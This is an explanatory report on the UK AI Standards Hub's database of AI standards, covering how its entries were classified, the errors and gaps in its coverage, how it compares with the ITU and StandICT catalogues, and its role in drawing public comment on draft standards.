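# The UK AI Standards Hub's Standards Database and Its Use as an Observatory

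## What the database is and why it was built

The AI Standards Database is an online catalogue of standards that relate to artificial intelligence. It belongs to the AI Standards Hub, which three UK organisations set up: the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Alan Turing Institute. The Hub opened the catalogue in October 2022 with nearly 300 standards, and by late 2025 it covered more than 500. Each standard has an entry, a page that describes the standard, gives its stage of development and links to the organisation responsible for it. The standards themselves are on those organisations' websites, often behind a paywall. In 2026 the Hub closed its website for a change of leadership, and the site was still closed on 23 November.

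### What a standard is

*Standards at a glance*, the AI Standards Hub's guide for newcomers, defines a standard as a document, developed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets common, repeatable rules or guidelines for an activity or its results. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "standard" can also mean an ethical norm, a professional code or a level of quality.

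Many AI standards cover matters such as management, auditing and transparency, rather than setting a safety test with a pass mark. ISO/IEC 42001, probably the best known, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it checks its own performance. *International Standards on AI*, a list from OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology, includes ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify such management systems. It also includes ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information that different people may need if an AI system is to be transparent to them.

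### Who writes standards

The prefix "ISO/IEC" stands for two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each has one member per country. They run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute. SC 42 writes AI standards and guides other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications, so a standard about AI may come from another committee. More than seventy committees, on subjects from nuclear instrumentation to lifts and photography, have access to SC 42's documents, and the committee on health informatics leads a joint working group with it.

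The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Governments drive most of its work, according to the UK government's digital standards strategy, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), though companies and universities can take part with limited rights. The standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a US-centred organisation with participants from more than 160 countries and no formal authority from governments.

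Europe has three regional standards bodies whose remits roughly match those of the international ones. CEN corresponds to ISO, CENELEC to IEC, and ETSI to ITU. CEN and CENELEC work on AI through a joint committee, JTC 21, which started work on 1 June 2021, according to the European Commission.

BSI, founded in 1901, is the UK's national standards body and represents the country in ISO, IEC and the European organisations. It does this through "mirror committees", which correspond to the international and European committees, agree a national position and supply the delegates. BSI also republishes ISO and IEC standards as British Standards unless it has a specific reason not to. Because of this practice, called national adoption, the same text can have more than one reference number.

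### From proposal to publication

Procedures differ between standards bodies, but in a later chapter of the same guide the AI Standards Hub summarises them in six stages. First, someone proposes a project, and the body checks that the work meets a need, falls within its remit and has the necessary resources. A working group of experts then writes a draft, which goes out for comments and a vote. If the draft fails, the group addresses the comments and drafts again. Next, the responsible committee reviews a final draft and approves it by consensus, and the standard is published. During the last stage, maintenance, standards bodies generally review each standard at least once every five years, though the Hub expected AI standards to need revision more often.

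ISO's process has more steps. A working draft becomes a committee draft (CD), which ISO circulates for comment and voting to the committee's participating members, the countries that have signed up to take an active part in its work. There may be several committee drafts. When the members agree on the technical content, the text becomes a draft international standard (DIS) and goes to all of ISO's national members for a vote. That ballot lasts 12 weeks, and ISO allows another eight for a ballot on the final draft. Along the way, the committee can send a text back or cancel the project, so some of the standards that a catalogue lists as "under development" will never be published.

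People outside the committees can influence an ISO text mainly around the time of the Draft International Standard (DIS) ballot, through their national standards body. ISO and BSI make drafts available for public comment, but some other bodies show theirs only to members or a selected group. A small company that first hears of a standard when it is published has missed the chance to change it and may wait years for another.

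### Why standards matter to AI governance

Voluntary standards can carry considerable legal weight. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements in fairly general language for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must manage risks, keep the system accurate and secure, and run a quality management system. The detail of how to meet these requirements is largely left to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to match the requirements of a law. Once the Commission publishes the reference of such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by other means that it meets those requirements.

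Much of what the Act requires of a company in practice will therefore depend on documents such as prEN 18286, on quality management, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. Both are draft European standards, and ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body, listed them among European AI projects in 2025.

The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as product safety, and it leaves much of the detailed rule-making to private organisations. Anyone who cares how the rules turn out has a reason to know which drafts exist and who is writing them. That includes people in the UK, because BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, so British experts can work on the standards that support this EU law.

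### The problem the Hub set out to solve

While planning the Hub, the partners held workshops with more than 140 stakeholders from across the UK. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Introduction to the AI Standards Database*, participants consistently said they lacked accessible, usable information about AI standards. They found it difficult to know which standards existed or were in development, and which were relevant to the use of AI in a particular sector or to a specific concern such as bias or explainability.

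In another post, the AI Standards Hub described six roundtables with AI developers, large companies that buy AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and experts who already worked with standards bodies. The partners also surveyed more than 300 people. Most of those consulted were keen to use and develop standards but had very little experience of standardisation. Every group rated the importance of standards higher than how much thought it had given them so far.

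This is the Hub's account of the demand for its own product, and the survey went to "interested individuals", so it can't show how common the problem was across the economy. But people who answered a survey about AI standards probably knew more about them than most, so their answers, if anything, understate how inexperienced people were in general.

The difficulty arose because each body lists its work on its own site and in its own terms. An ISO list of SC 42's projects, for example, shows a draft on measuring the performance of AI classifiers with the code 40.00, followed by a document on nearly the same subject with the code 90.92. A visitor would have to know that 40.00 means a newly registered DIS and 90.92 means a published document due for revision. That list covers only one committee, so for a fuller picture the visitor would also have to search the sites of ITU, IEEE, ETSI and others,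 and look for AI work in committees whose names don't suggest it.

Price makes this worse. Some bodies give their standards away and others sell them, so a reader who can't tell from the title and summary whether a standard applies may have to pay to find out. The difficulty also exists outside the UK. *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes AI standardisation as an intricate web, with hundreds of standards already in existence even though each takes a great deal of time and expertise to make. A single searchable catalogue can save people much of the searching and show which standards are free, but it doesn't change the price of the others.

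### The Hub and its partners

The government announced the Hub on 12 January 2022 as a pilot under its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan published the previous September. The Hub was meant to increase British influence over AI standards as well as help people search for them. "We want the UK to lead the world in developing AI standards," said Chris Philp, then the technology minister, in the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The first task on the pilot's list was to increase British engagement in standards-making by bringing together information about standards and the projects to develop them. On this reasoning, people who know of a draft can comment on it or join the committee, and the UK gains influence as more of them do. The catalogue therefore had to cover drafts as well as finished standards.

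The Hub launched on 12 October 2022, with 108 people attending in person and 916 online. Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* (2022) carried the partners' statements. Scott Steedman of BSI singled out ISO/IEC 42001, then in development, and said that BSI would champion it as a British Standard.

Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023), in *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, an independent review for the government, set out who did what during the six-month pilot. The Turing, the national institute for data science and AI, led the project, dealt with the government on the partners' behalf and contributed its research on AI and society. BSI brought its knowledge of how standards bodies work. NPL, the national measurement institute, brought expertise in measurement, including ways to measure confidence in AI. (NPL also maintains the UK's primary measurement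 standards, the references against which others calibrate their instruments. That is a different sense of the word again.)

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) provided about £1.3 million in seed funding for the pilot, and the partners made contributions in kind. The partners also credited DSIT with helping the Hub win recognition as commercially neutral, which was not guaranteed because one of the three partners sells standards.

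Long-term funding was a worry from the beginning. The partners told Taylor and colleagues that the six-month horizon, and uncertainty about what would follow, had limited their ability to set long-term goals. They hoped the government would keep contributing, while DSIT wanted a wider range of funders and full ownership by the partners. The evaluators recommended that the partners spend the next six months planning for the following two to three years, and that DSIT prepare an exit strategy in case it withdrew. Long-term funding matters more for a catalogue than for a one-off report, because draft standards change and somebody has to keep the records current.

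The AI Standards Hub organised its work under four "pillars". The first was the observatory, the Hub's name for the libraries on its website, through which users could follow AI standardisation in the UK and abroad. The standards database was the main library, and others held policy documents and research. The second pillar was community and collaboration, which consisted of workshops, events and online forums. The third was training, with e-learning modules on how standards bodies work and how to take part in them. The fourth was research and analysis, for which the Hub produced its own studies, such as surveys of the field and analyses of gaps in it.

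### The transition of 2026

The Hub was still expanding in March 2026, when it announced that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had joined the partnership. UKAS, the national accreditation body, assesses the organisations that test, inspect and certify others. It brought expertise in what happens after a standard is published, when someone has to judge whether a company meets it. A UKAS manager joined speakers from NPL, BSI and the Turing to open the Hub's second Global Summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March. The programme from the AI Standards Hub (2026) also shows that Florian Ostmann, who had led the work on the Hub at the Turing, had by then moved to the London School of Economics.

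By 11 August the AI Standards Hub had replaced its front page with a notice announcing that NPL and BSI would lead the next phase, and that the Turing was stepping back from its leadership role as it moved to a new mission on AI for national resilience. The partners wrote that the site "will reopen soon" but gave no date. The same notice was up on 23 November, and there has been no sign of a reopening since.

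Some pages may have stayed reachable at their own addresses after the front page had gone, because copies of the Hub's post about its origins and of the summit programme are dated 25 and 27 August. No such copy of a database page has been found, so it is unclear whether someone with a direct link could still open an entry after August.

The UK government's digital standards strategy of 17 June 2026 mentions the Hub once, as an example of the initiatives through which the government will support people who face barriers to taking part in standards bodies. This implies that the government expected the Hub to continue, but the strategy does not mention its new leadership, funding or website. In January the government chose NPL to run a new Centre for AI Measurement, and NPL presented its role in the Hub alongside that job. The transition notice does not mention the database, and it is still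 unclear whether the catalogue will return with its old records and features.

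## How an entry is built and classified

Each database entry combined a description of a standard with labels, such as "published" or "horizontal", that let users search the work of many standards bodies with one set of menus. The AI Standards Hub listed most of these labels when it introduced the database in 2022.

### The fields

| Field | Values | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | ISO, IEEE, ETSI and others | Who publishes the standard? |
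| Committee | For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Which group of experts is responsible for it? |
| Development stage | Pre-draft, draft or published | Is it finished? |
| Domain | Horizontal or vertical | Does it apply across sectors, or to one sector or use? |
| Application area | For example, computer vision or robotics | What kind of AI does it concern? |
| Type | For example, terminology or processes | What kind of content does it have? |
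| Topic | For example, privacy or explainability | Which concern does it address? |
| Scope | AI-specific or AI-enabling | Is it wholly about AI? |
| Free access | Yes or no | Can people read it without paying? |
| Open for comment | Yes or no | Can the public comment on the draft now? |
| Under revision | Yes or no | Is a new version of a published standard on the way? |
| Legal status | UK designated or EU harmonised | Does following it help to show compliance with a law? |

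The Hub defined "domain" in two ways. The launch post defines it as the distinction between horizontal and vertical standards. The help text for the *Standards Database* page, which survives on what looks like a test copy of the site, defines it as the industry or sector that a standard covers, such as energy. The two definitions may be compatible if the menu listed "horizontal" alongside named sectors, but a user who had read only one could easily misunderstand the filter.

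"Scope" also had two meanings. As a filter, it separated AI-specific standards from AI-enabling ones, which deal with related matters such as data or IT governance. On an entry's page, it was the heading above the standard's own statement of what it covers.

The AI Standards Hub's guide for newcomers helps explain "type" by describing five kinds of standard. Terminology standards set a shared vocabulary. Process and management standards describe how an organisation should carry out tasks such as managing risk. Testing and performance standards give repeatable tests and thresholds, such as the accuracy a medical device must reach before doctors can safely use it. Measurement standards supply the metrics and reference points for those tests, and interface standards help products work together. The database's labels grouped standards slightly differently, since the Hub's *Measurement and test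 methods* page covers both measurement and testing.

The legal status field recorded whether a standard had official recognition in the UK or the EU. A designated standard is the UK equivalent of an EU harmonised standard and gives a similar presumption of conformity.

### A worked search

Users could look up a standard by keyword or browse by combining filters. They could then sort the results by publication date, last update, title or committee reference. Taylor and colleagues reported an estimated 6,000 or more searches during the six-month pilot, and the users they heard from found sorting, filtering and the development stage particularly useful.

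Suppose a hospital is buying software that flags suspicious scans and wants to know what explanations it should expect from the supplier. To find published standards it could read for free, it would have chosen "Explainability and transparency" as the topic on the Hub's site, set the stage to "published" and switched on the free-access filter. The results should have included IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, because it is published and free, and it covers medical diagnosis systems.

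Some other results would have been less useful. The AI Standards Hub's *Explainability and transparency* page includes an ITU document on the provenance of big data. Most ITU standards are free, so the document would probably have passed all three filters. But knowing where data came from does little to help a doctor understand why the software flagged a particular scan.

The free-access filter would probably have removed the most relevant document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, because ISO and BSI sell most of their standards. This specification covers making AI systems explainable, and BSI promoted it in September 2025 with healthcare as one of its examples. The hospital would have done better to search without the filter, read the summaries, and then decide whether anything was worth buying.

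Adding a healthcare filter could have excluded IEEE 7001, because the Hub classed it as horizontal. The hospital needed a separate search for healthcare standards, without the explainability topic. That search might have found the American standards on the AI Standards Hub's *ANSI American National Standards Institute* page, which include one on definitions for AI in health care and another on managing and safeguarding data. The hospital would also have missed a draft on AI in medical laboratories, which appeared on the live *Standards Database* page in spring 2026, because it asked only for published standards. If it ran its own laboratory, it might have wanted to comment on that draft.

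### The entry for ISO/IEC 42001

The AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* entry lists a date for each stage: pre-draft (26 August 2020), draft (9 November 2022) and publication (18 December 2023). The standard therefore took 805 days to go from pre-draft to draft and another 404 to reach publication, about three years and four months in total. IEC (2023) gives the same publication date.

The meaning of the first two dates is less clear. A record from a standards reseller, iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, gives the project's due date as 26 August 2023, exactly three years after the first date in the Hub's entry. This suggests that ISO approved or registered the project on the first date, with a three-year deadline that the project missed by almost four months. The second date probably marks the release of the draft international standard (DIS). A post on the entry's page gives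 2 January 2023 as the deadline for public comments on that draft, which would fit a November release.

If this reading is right, the name "pre-draft" is misleading, because the 805 days would include the working drafts and committee drafts. Experts would have been writing and arguing over the text for most of that time. Someone who saw "pre-draft" and waited for a draft to read could have missed the period when committee members had the most influence over the text.

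The entry also included a statement of the standard's scope, about 100 words long and marked as BSI's copyright from 2022. The wording differs slightly from the final version published the following year, which Standards Australia's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page reproduces. The Hub's text describes the standard as helping an organisation meet applicable "regulatory requirements", but the final version has only "requirements". The final version also adds "provide" to the Hub's description of organisations that "develop or use" AI systems.

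The Hub most likely copied the text from the 2022 draft and didn't replace it. The differences are small, but a compliance officer might reasonably care whether a standard's stated purposes include helping with regulation in particular. The Hub last updated the entry on 18 July 2024, seven months after the standard's publication, so it evidently changed or resaved the record without checking this part against the final standard.

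Other catalogues used the Hub's material too. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* credits the Hub for its information on ISO/IEC 42001, and its description also has a 2022 copyright mark.

### The entry for IEEE 7001

The AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 7001-2021* entry shows only one date, 4 March 2022, which matches the publication date in a university library's record of IEEE (2022). The "2021" in the reference number is the year IEEE approved the standard, so a user sorting by publication date would find it among the 2022 standards. The ISO/IEC 42001 entry has enough dates to calculate how long that standard took to write, but this entry does not. This may be because ISO publishes a date for each step of a project, which the Hub could copy, while IEEE's public records contain fewer dates.

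According to a note, the standard is free through IEEE's GET programme, which opens selected standards to the public. The note is more helpful than a bare "yes" because readers can see how to get free access.

The abstract's text comes from the publisher and opens with "New IEEE Standard – Active", a stock phrase that also appears in ANSI's shop listing, *IEEE 7001-2021*. Copying the text made it easier to fill hundreds of entries, but the copied status note would become wrong if IEEE withdrew or replaced the standard.

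The scope statement is more than 350 words long, over three times the length of the one for ISO/IEC 42001, and much more informative. A reader learns that the standard applies to care robots and chatbots as well as diagnosis systems, and that it defines levels of transparency an assessor can test. It also excludes advice on how to design a transparent system and the question of how transparent one system is to another. The hospital in the example could decide from this text alone whether to open the full document. The usefulness of an entry therefore depended a good deal on what the publisher had written.

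### How well the labels work

The three development stages replaced much finer scales. Each code in ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* combines a stage with a step within it. In 10.99, for example, 10 stands for the proposal stage and 99 for a decision to proceed, so the code means that ISO has approved a new project. In mid-2026, ISO's list of SC 42 projects and standards used 14 different codes. BSI's *ART/1* page, for the British AI committee, has six stages, including separate ones for public comment and approval. With three broad labels, users could compare work from all these bodies, and the filter for open consultations restored one of the more useful distinctions.

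The Hub's scheme has no obvious place for a withdrawn edition. ISO lists three records for TR 24030, a collection of AI use cases: the 2021 edition, which it has withdrawn; the current edition, which it plans to revise; and an approved project for the next edition. Under the Hub's scheme, the current edition would be published and under revision, and the new project would be pre-draft. If the withdrawn edition were labelled "published", a user might follow a document that ISO no longer supports.

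The subject labels were uneven. The AI Standards Hub's *Process, management and governance* page includes an ETSI specification on AI "management" in 5G, which means running a telecoms network and would be of little use to someone looking for advice on how a company should oversee its AI. The same page lists a project on "AI-enhanced nudging" under a committee document number, CEN/CLC/JTC 21 N 148. ISO lists a draft with the same title as number 25029. If the two are the same project, a search for the ISO number might have missed the Hub's entry.

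A more serious error appears on the AI Standards Hub's *Bias and discrimination* page. One entry is titled "Criteria for concept systems" and numbered ISO/IEC 5394:2024, but it describes an AI management system in almost the same words as the scope of ISO/IEC 42001. The entry also has an SC 42 document number, but its title doesn't appear in ISO's list of SC 42's work. The title and description almost certainly belong to different standards. Perhaps the record began as a proposal for the management system standard and later acquired the title of another project with the same number. Anyone who followed the entry to the publisher's site could have bought the wrong standard.

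Classification also involves choices that people can reasonably make differently. The Hub called IEEE 7001 horizontal, while StandICT.eu's record, *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, lists it under "Citiverse", a European policy heading for virtual worlds connected with cities. The database described in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* sorts publications by type, such as international standards, national standards and technical reports, and then by how people use the AI. Users therefore can't expect the same search to return the same results in each catalogue. Participants in the pilot evaluation suggested a shared classification that other countries could adopt, which would have removed some of these differences.

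### The "last updated" date

The entries for ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE 7001 both show 18 July 2024 as the date of their last update. The same date appears on the three entries on the bias page, the three on the explainability page and all five in another AI Standards Hub listing of process standards. These 13 entries cover work by several standards bodies on subjects as different as speech interfaces and information security. That work is very unlikely to have all changed on one day, so the Hub probably edited or re-imported many records at once.

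The same pattern appears in spring 2026, when all ten entries on the database's main page have the date 27 April 2026, including documents from CEN, ITU and VDI, the German engineers' association. If the page lists the latest updates first, that would explain why these entries appear together, but not why so many share a date.

Sorting by last update therefore showed which records the Hub had handled recently, which may have had little to do with which standards had changed. A recent date also didn't mean that someone had checked the whole entry, as the old scope text for ISO/IEC 42001 shows. For published standards this was mostly an inconvenience, because users could click through to the publisher's own page. It was a bigger problem for drafts, because a ballot on a DIS lasts 12 weeks. A Hub listing from 2025 shows an update on 14 April of that year, more than a year before the April 2026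 update. The Hub may well have updated individual entries in between, but if it relied mainly on occasional bulk edits, a consultation could have opened and closed without ever appearing under the "open for comment" filter.

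## What the database covers and what it misses

The database opened in October 2022 with nearly 300 standards from 15 standards bodies. By the end of the pilot in March 2023 it had 346, according to Taylor and colleagues. The AI Standards Hub gave the size as "300+" on a services page in July 2024 and as "more than 400" in a 2025 listing. A copy of the database page from 30 May 2026 has "more than 500".

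Only 346 looks like an exact count. The other figures are round numbers, so they don't show how fast the database grew in any one year. "300+" could mean that it hadn't grown since the pilot or that it had nearly reached 400. Between March 2023 and May 2026 it gained at least 150 entries, or about one a week. The published figure could also be out of date. The test copy of the site has entries with updates from January 2025, but its text still gives the total as "nearly 300".

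### What counted as an AI standard

In its launch post, the AI Standards Hub defined the database's scope broadly, including published and draft standards, both AI-specific and AI-enabling. It focused on standards bodies that produce a lot of AI-related work, naming ISO, IEC, ITU, ETSI and IEEE. It didn't explain how closely an AI-enabling standard had to relate to AI.

Counting general software standards can change the total a great deal. One page of the test copy from the AI Standards Hub lists 13 entries, and judging by their summaries, only three are wholly about AI: a set of terms for machine learning, a quality model for AI systems and a guide to testing them. The others include three standards on system architecture, one on managing families of software products and one with templates for test documents. These could be included because AI systems are software and their developers need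 to document tests, but the same reasoning applies to other software, so it is hard to say which general software standards to leave out.

Drafts also raise the count, and sometimes a project appears twice. The AI Standards Hub's *CEN European Committee for Standardization* page lists a proposal called "Green and sustainable AI (N 256)" and a finished report, CEN/CLC/TR 18145:2025, on environmentally sustainable AI. Their summaries describe the same framework in almost the same words, so the proposal very probably became the report and kept its own entry. Another Hub listing has two IEEE entries with identical summaries, on how governments should buy AI. Amendments can also have their own entries. One example is a planned European amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing machine-learning systems.

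The Hub was inconsistent in how it listed national and European adoptions of international standards. Its entry for *ISO/IEC 42006* put the British and European reference number under the international one, so a single entry covered both versions. But ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, seems to have had two entries. The CEN page lists the European adoption, and the summary on the test copy differs from it by a few words, which suggests a separate entry for the international version. Listing both can help users, since an EU law may give legal effect only to the European version, but it makes the number of entries higher than the number of different texts.

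### Ten entries from May 2026

The copy of the database page from 30 May 2026 shows ten entries. They probably come from one batch of updates and are not a representative sample. The labels in the last column of the table are judgements based on the visible summaries, not the Hub's own labels.

| Subject | Standards body shown | Stage | Wholly about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data transactions | CEN | Draft | No |
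| No summary | ITU | Published | Unclear |
| Communication networks on construction sites | VDI | Published | No |
| Digital transformation in outsourced business services | ISO | Published | No |
| Explainability of AI systems | None | Published | Yes |
| No summary | ITU | Published | Unclear |
| Smart cities and public health emergencies | Danish Standards | Draft | No |
| Harm from generative AI | None | Published | Yes |
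| Continuous auditing of AI systems | None | Published | Yes |
| AI in medical laboratories | Danish Standards | Draft | Yes |

The range of subjects is partly a strength. The catalogue can help someone who runs a medical laboratory find a draft about AI on a Danish website that they might never think to check.

The construction document's inclusion is harder to justify. According to the AI Standards Hub's *VDI-EE 2559* entry, it came out on 3 January 2026 and gives advice on secure and reliable communication networks for building sites. The abstract mentions AI twice, once as a way to monitor progress on a site and once as something good networks make possible. The abstract also calls the document an "expert recommendation", and the entry doesn't make clear whether that meets the Hub's definition of a standard.

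The AI Standards Hub's outsourcing entry, *ISO/IEC TS 30105-9:2023*, mixes two versions of a document. It has the title of the international text and lists ISO as the standards body, but its summary describes SA/SNZ TS ISO/IEC 30105.9:2025. That version is a joint Australian and New Zealand adoption, as Standards New Zealand's *4 Joint Australian/New Zealand Adoptions of ISO/IEC Technical Specification (Public Consultation)* confirms. A British user who followed the summary could have ended up with the wrong edition. The entry shows that adoptions from well outside Europe could get into the database. It doesn't prove double counting, because the database may have had no other entry for the ISO original.

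The two Danish drafts may be a similar case. The one on smart cities uses evidence "from as many countries as possible", which sounds more like an international project than a Danish one. National bodies often circulate international and European drafts for comment, as BSI does, and Danish Standards may have been doing the same. If so, the entries named the organisation that supplied the drafts, and a user who filtered by ISO or CEN would have missed them. The same filter might have missed the document on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, because the listing shows no standards body next to it.

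A different page can give a very different impression of the database. Of the 15 entries in the 2025 listing, 11 are from IEEE, and most of those are about AI itself, including several on large language models. The page from May 2026 has none marked as IEEE. Percentages from either page would reflect the Hub's recent updates more than the database as a whole.

### How much of SC 42's work it included

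A fairer test is to check whether the documents on an outside list appear in the database. The obvious list to use is that of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. In June 2026 ISO listed 93 documents under the committee, of which 43 were published, 49 were under development and one had been withdrawn. The total falls to 84 if one excludes the withdrawn edition, four amendments and four new editions of documents already on the list.

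At least six of the 93 were in the database in some form. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006, TS 6254 and the quality model for AI systems had entries, while the main terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and the amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 appeared as European versions. The draft on "AI-enhanced nudging" was probably a seventh. Copies of only a few of the database's pages are available, so the true number may be higher, and this count can't be used to work out what share of the committee's work the Hub covered.

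The entry for ISO/IEC 42006 allows a small check on the database's accuracy. In June 2025 the Hub correctly listed the standard as a draft, since ISO didn't publish it until July. But the Hub hadn't updated the entry for 11 months, and nothing in it indicated that publication was so close.

Much AI standardisation happens outside SC 42. Even if the Hub had included every current document on SC 42's list, those documents would have made up less than a fifth of the database's 500 or more entries. Many of the rest came from ITU. The AI Standards Hub's *ITU International Telecommunication Union* page covers topics that people following only SC 42 would have missed, including methods for evaluating language models that look up documents before answering, quality requirements for medical software that uses machine learning, and the management of network operating costs.

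### The ITU-led database

The AI Standards Exchange Database is newer and larger than the Hub's database. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations agreement that proposed an exchange for information about AI standards. ISO, IEC and ITU proposed the database at a summit in India that October. ITU then set it up in partnership with the Hub, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

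The AI Standards Exchange Database launched on 11 July 2025 with more than 700 standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). These came from ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE and IETF, and IEEE (2025) put its own share at more than 100. By June 2026 the total had passed 870, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* page.

Each record in ITU's database has fields for an industry, the human activity that the AI system automates, an application area, examples of use and open-source code. This could suit a bank that wants to find everything relevant to automated lending. If the bank were mainly worried about unfair decisions, searching by the Hub's "bias and discrimination" topic would have been more direct.

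The totals don't establish that ITU's database covers AI standards more completely than the Hub's did, because ITU counts technical papers, guides and "other publications" alongside standards. ITU says standards bodies can also submit their own documents through an online form, so its total depends on which bodies take part and how broadly each defines AI. The Hub used its own broad definition, and some of its entries were duplicates or adoptions.

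The two catalogues also included standards from different bodies. ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions* lists only the five original contributors, though ITU invited others to join. ETSI, CEN and BSI, all covered by the Hub, are not among the five. Much of the international material was probably in both catalogues, but ITU has not published a figure for the overlap. Now that the Hub's site is closed, ITU's database is the nearest substitute for international standards, but someone looking for a European or British standard may have to go to the body that wrote it.

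### The StandICT repository

StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports European experts in standardisation, runs a repository covering all information and communication technology. By May 2024 it had recorded more than 2,500 standards and over 300 working groups. AI was the repository's most visited topic, but the project didn't report how many of the standards were about AI, so that number can't be compared with the Hub's 500.

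Its totals are hard to interpret. A later summary, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The legacy of StandICT.eu 2026*, gives 2,040 "selected" standards and doesn't explain why the number is lower. The project may have removed old records or counted them differently. Some records aren't standards, such as StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, which describes a committee. StandICT.eu also applies the AI topic loosely, filing an ITU project on smart home gateways under it.

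The repository draws on more organisations than ITU's database did at launch. Its sources include the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, and NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute. According to Trust-IT Services' *StandICT.eu 2029*, the project's fourth edition has begun and continues its work on the observatory.

### What falls outside

Because the Hub didn't hold the full texts, a keyword search of its site couldn't find a word that appeared only in the body of a standard. ITU's database doesn't hold full texts either.

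The Hub also didn't rate standards or record how many organisations used them. It hoped users would supply some of this, and let them review a standard, comment on it and say whether they had used it. But the ten entries from May 2026 had no replies or followers, and the 15 in the 2025 listing had no replies. Some entries may have been too new to attract any. Still, a hospital choosing between two standards on explainability would have learned little about which one suppliers followed.

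The documents in the database differ greatly in standing. For example, the CEN page includes CWA 17239, on big data in fish farming. CWA stands for "CEN Workshop Agreement", a document that workshop participants approve among themselves, without the national votes that a full European standard needs. The listing gives it the same kind of entry as a European standard on AI terminology, so a newcomer would have to know what the prefix means to see the difference.

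Many influential documents serve as standards but come from outside the standards bodies. The Hub kept governments' laws, strategies and other policy documents in a separate library, which held 98 items at the end of the pilot. Another library held 71 research publications. The Hub also kept studies about standards out of the standards database, such as the European Commission report in the AI Standards Hub's *AI Watch* entry, which compares existing standards with the proposed AI Act. But the boundary wasn't strict, as the 2025 listing of standards includes a guide to the glossary of terms for trustworthy AI from NIST, a government agency.

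The Hub had no separate library for companies' documents, such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Developers at many other companies adopted the protocol, so in practice it works much like an interface standard. The Hub might have listed such a specification under policy or research, but neither label fits well, and none of the listings described here includes one.

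Informal groups are a less clear case, because some of them are standards bodies that lack only official status. IETF and W3C write standards that much of the internet depends on, and anyone can follow most of their work online. Neither is among the five bodies the Hub named at launch or appears in these listings, though the Hub may have covered them elsewhere. IETF has been working on a way for websites to state whether AI developers may use their content. A publisher wanting to follow that project would have done better to start with IETF's own site.

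## How the database works as an observatory

The database let people track changes to standards as well as look up their current status. According to the AI Standards Hub, anyone who set up an account on its site could follow a standard, which saved it to a personal list, and would get a notification when the Hub updated the entry. Such updates included a draft entering public consultation or becoming a published standard. The Hub was still advertising these notifications on its front page in July 2024.

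### From a change of stage to a comment

When a standards body opened a consultation on a draft, someone at the Hub had to notice and update the database entry. The site then notified the entry's followers, who could click through to the consultation, read the draft and comment. Their comments went to the standards body, not to the Hub. British users commenting on an international standard normally sent their comments to BSI.

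For example, the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 came out on 9 November 2022, four weeks after the Hub opened. In the discussion forum on the draft's Hub entry, someone called Jon posted a "last call" for comments, which were due by 2 January 2023. Jon directed readers to BSI's standards development site, where they could see the draft and comment on it after creating a free account. In a second post, someone called Tim said that the UK comment period had closed earlier that week but that people still had a couple of days to respond, and offered to send them the forms. Jon and Tim probably worked for one of the Hub's partners, since Tim could still get comments in after the public deadline.

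The deadline fell 54 days after the draft date. ISO's ballot lasts 12 weeks, so if it opened on 9 November it would have run until 1 February. BSI presumably stopped taking comments early to give its committee time to agree a position. The reminder was useful because a British company that knew only ISO's timetable could have been a month late.

This was an easy case, though, because BSI had singled out ISO/IEC 42001 at the Hub's launch and the Hub ran a workshop on it for certification bodies. A less prominent draft may have had no one to post reminders about it. The posts also do not show whether anyone commented as a result.

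BSI's consultation pages gave newcomers little help. *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2022/Amd 1 Information technology*, the page on an amendment to the main AI terminology standard, names the committee and has fields for the comment period and the number of comments, which was zero in one copy. People who had trouble with the site could email a completed template.

Users could also hear about changes through the Hub's fortnightly newsletter, without following any entries. Around the end of the pilot, it had 1,030 subscribers, more than the 869 accounts on the site.

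### The policy and research libraries

New laws and government strategies are often the reason a standard is being written, so the observatory collected those too. The policy library included the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation and World Health Organization guidance on AI in health. The AI Standards Hub also listed the UK and Scottish AI strategies and an American plan for federal involvement in technical standards. The research library held studies of AI regulation and of standardisation in general.

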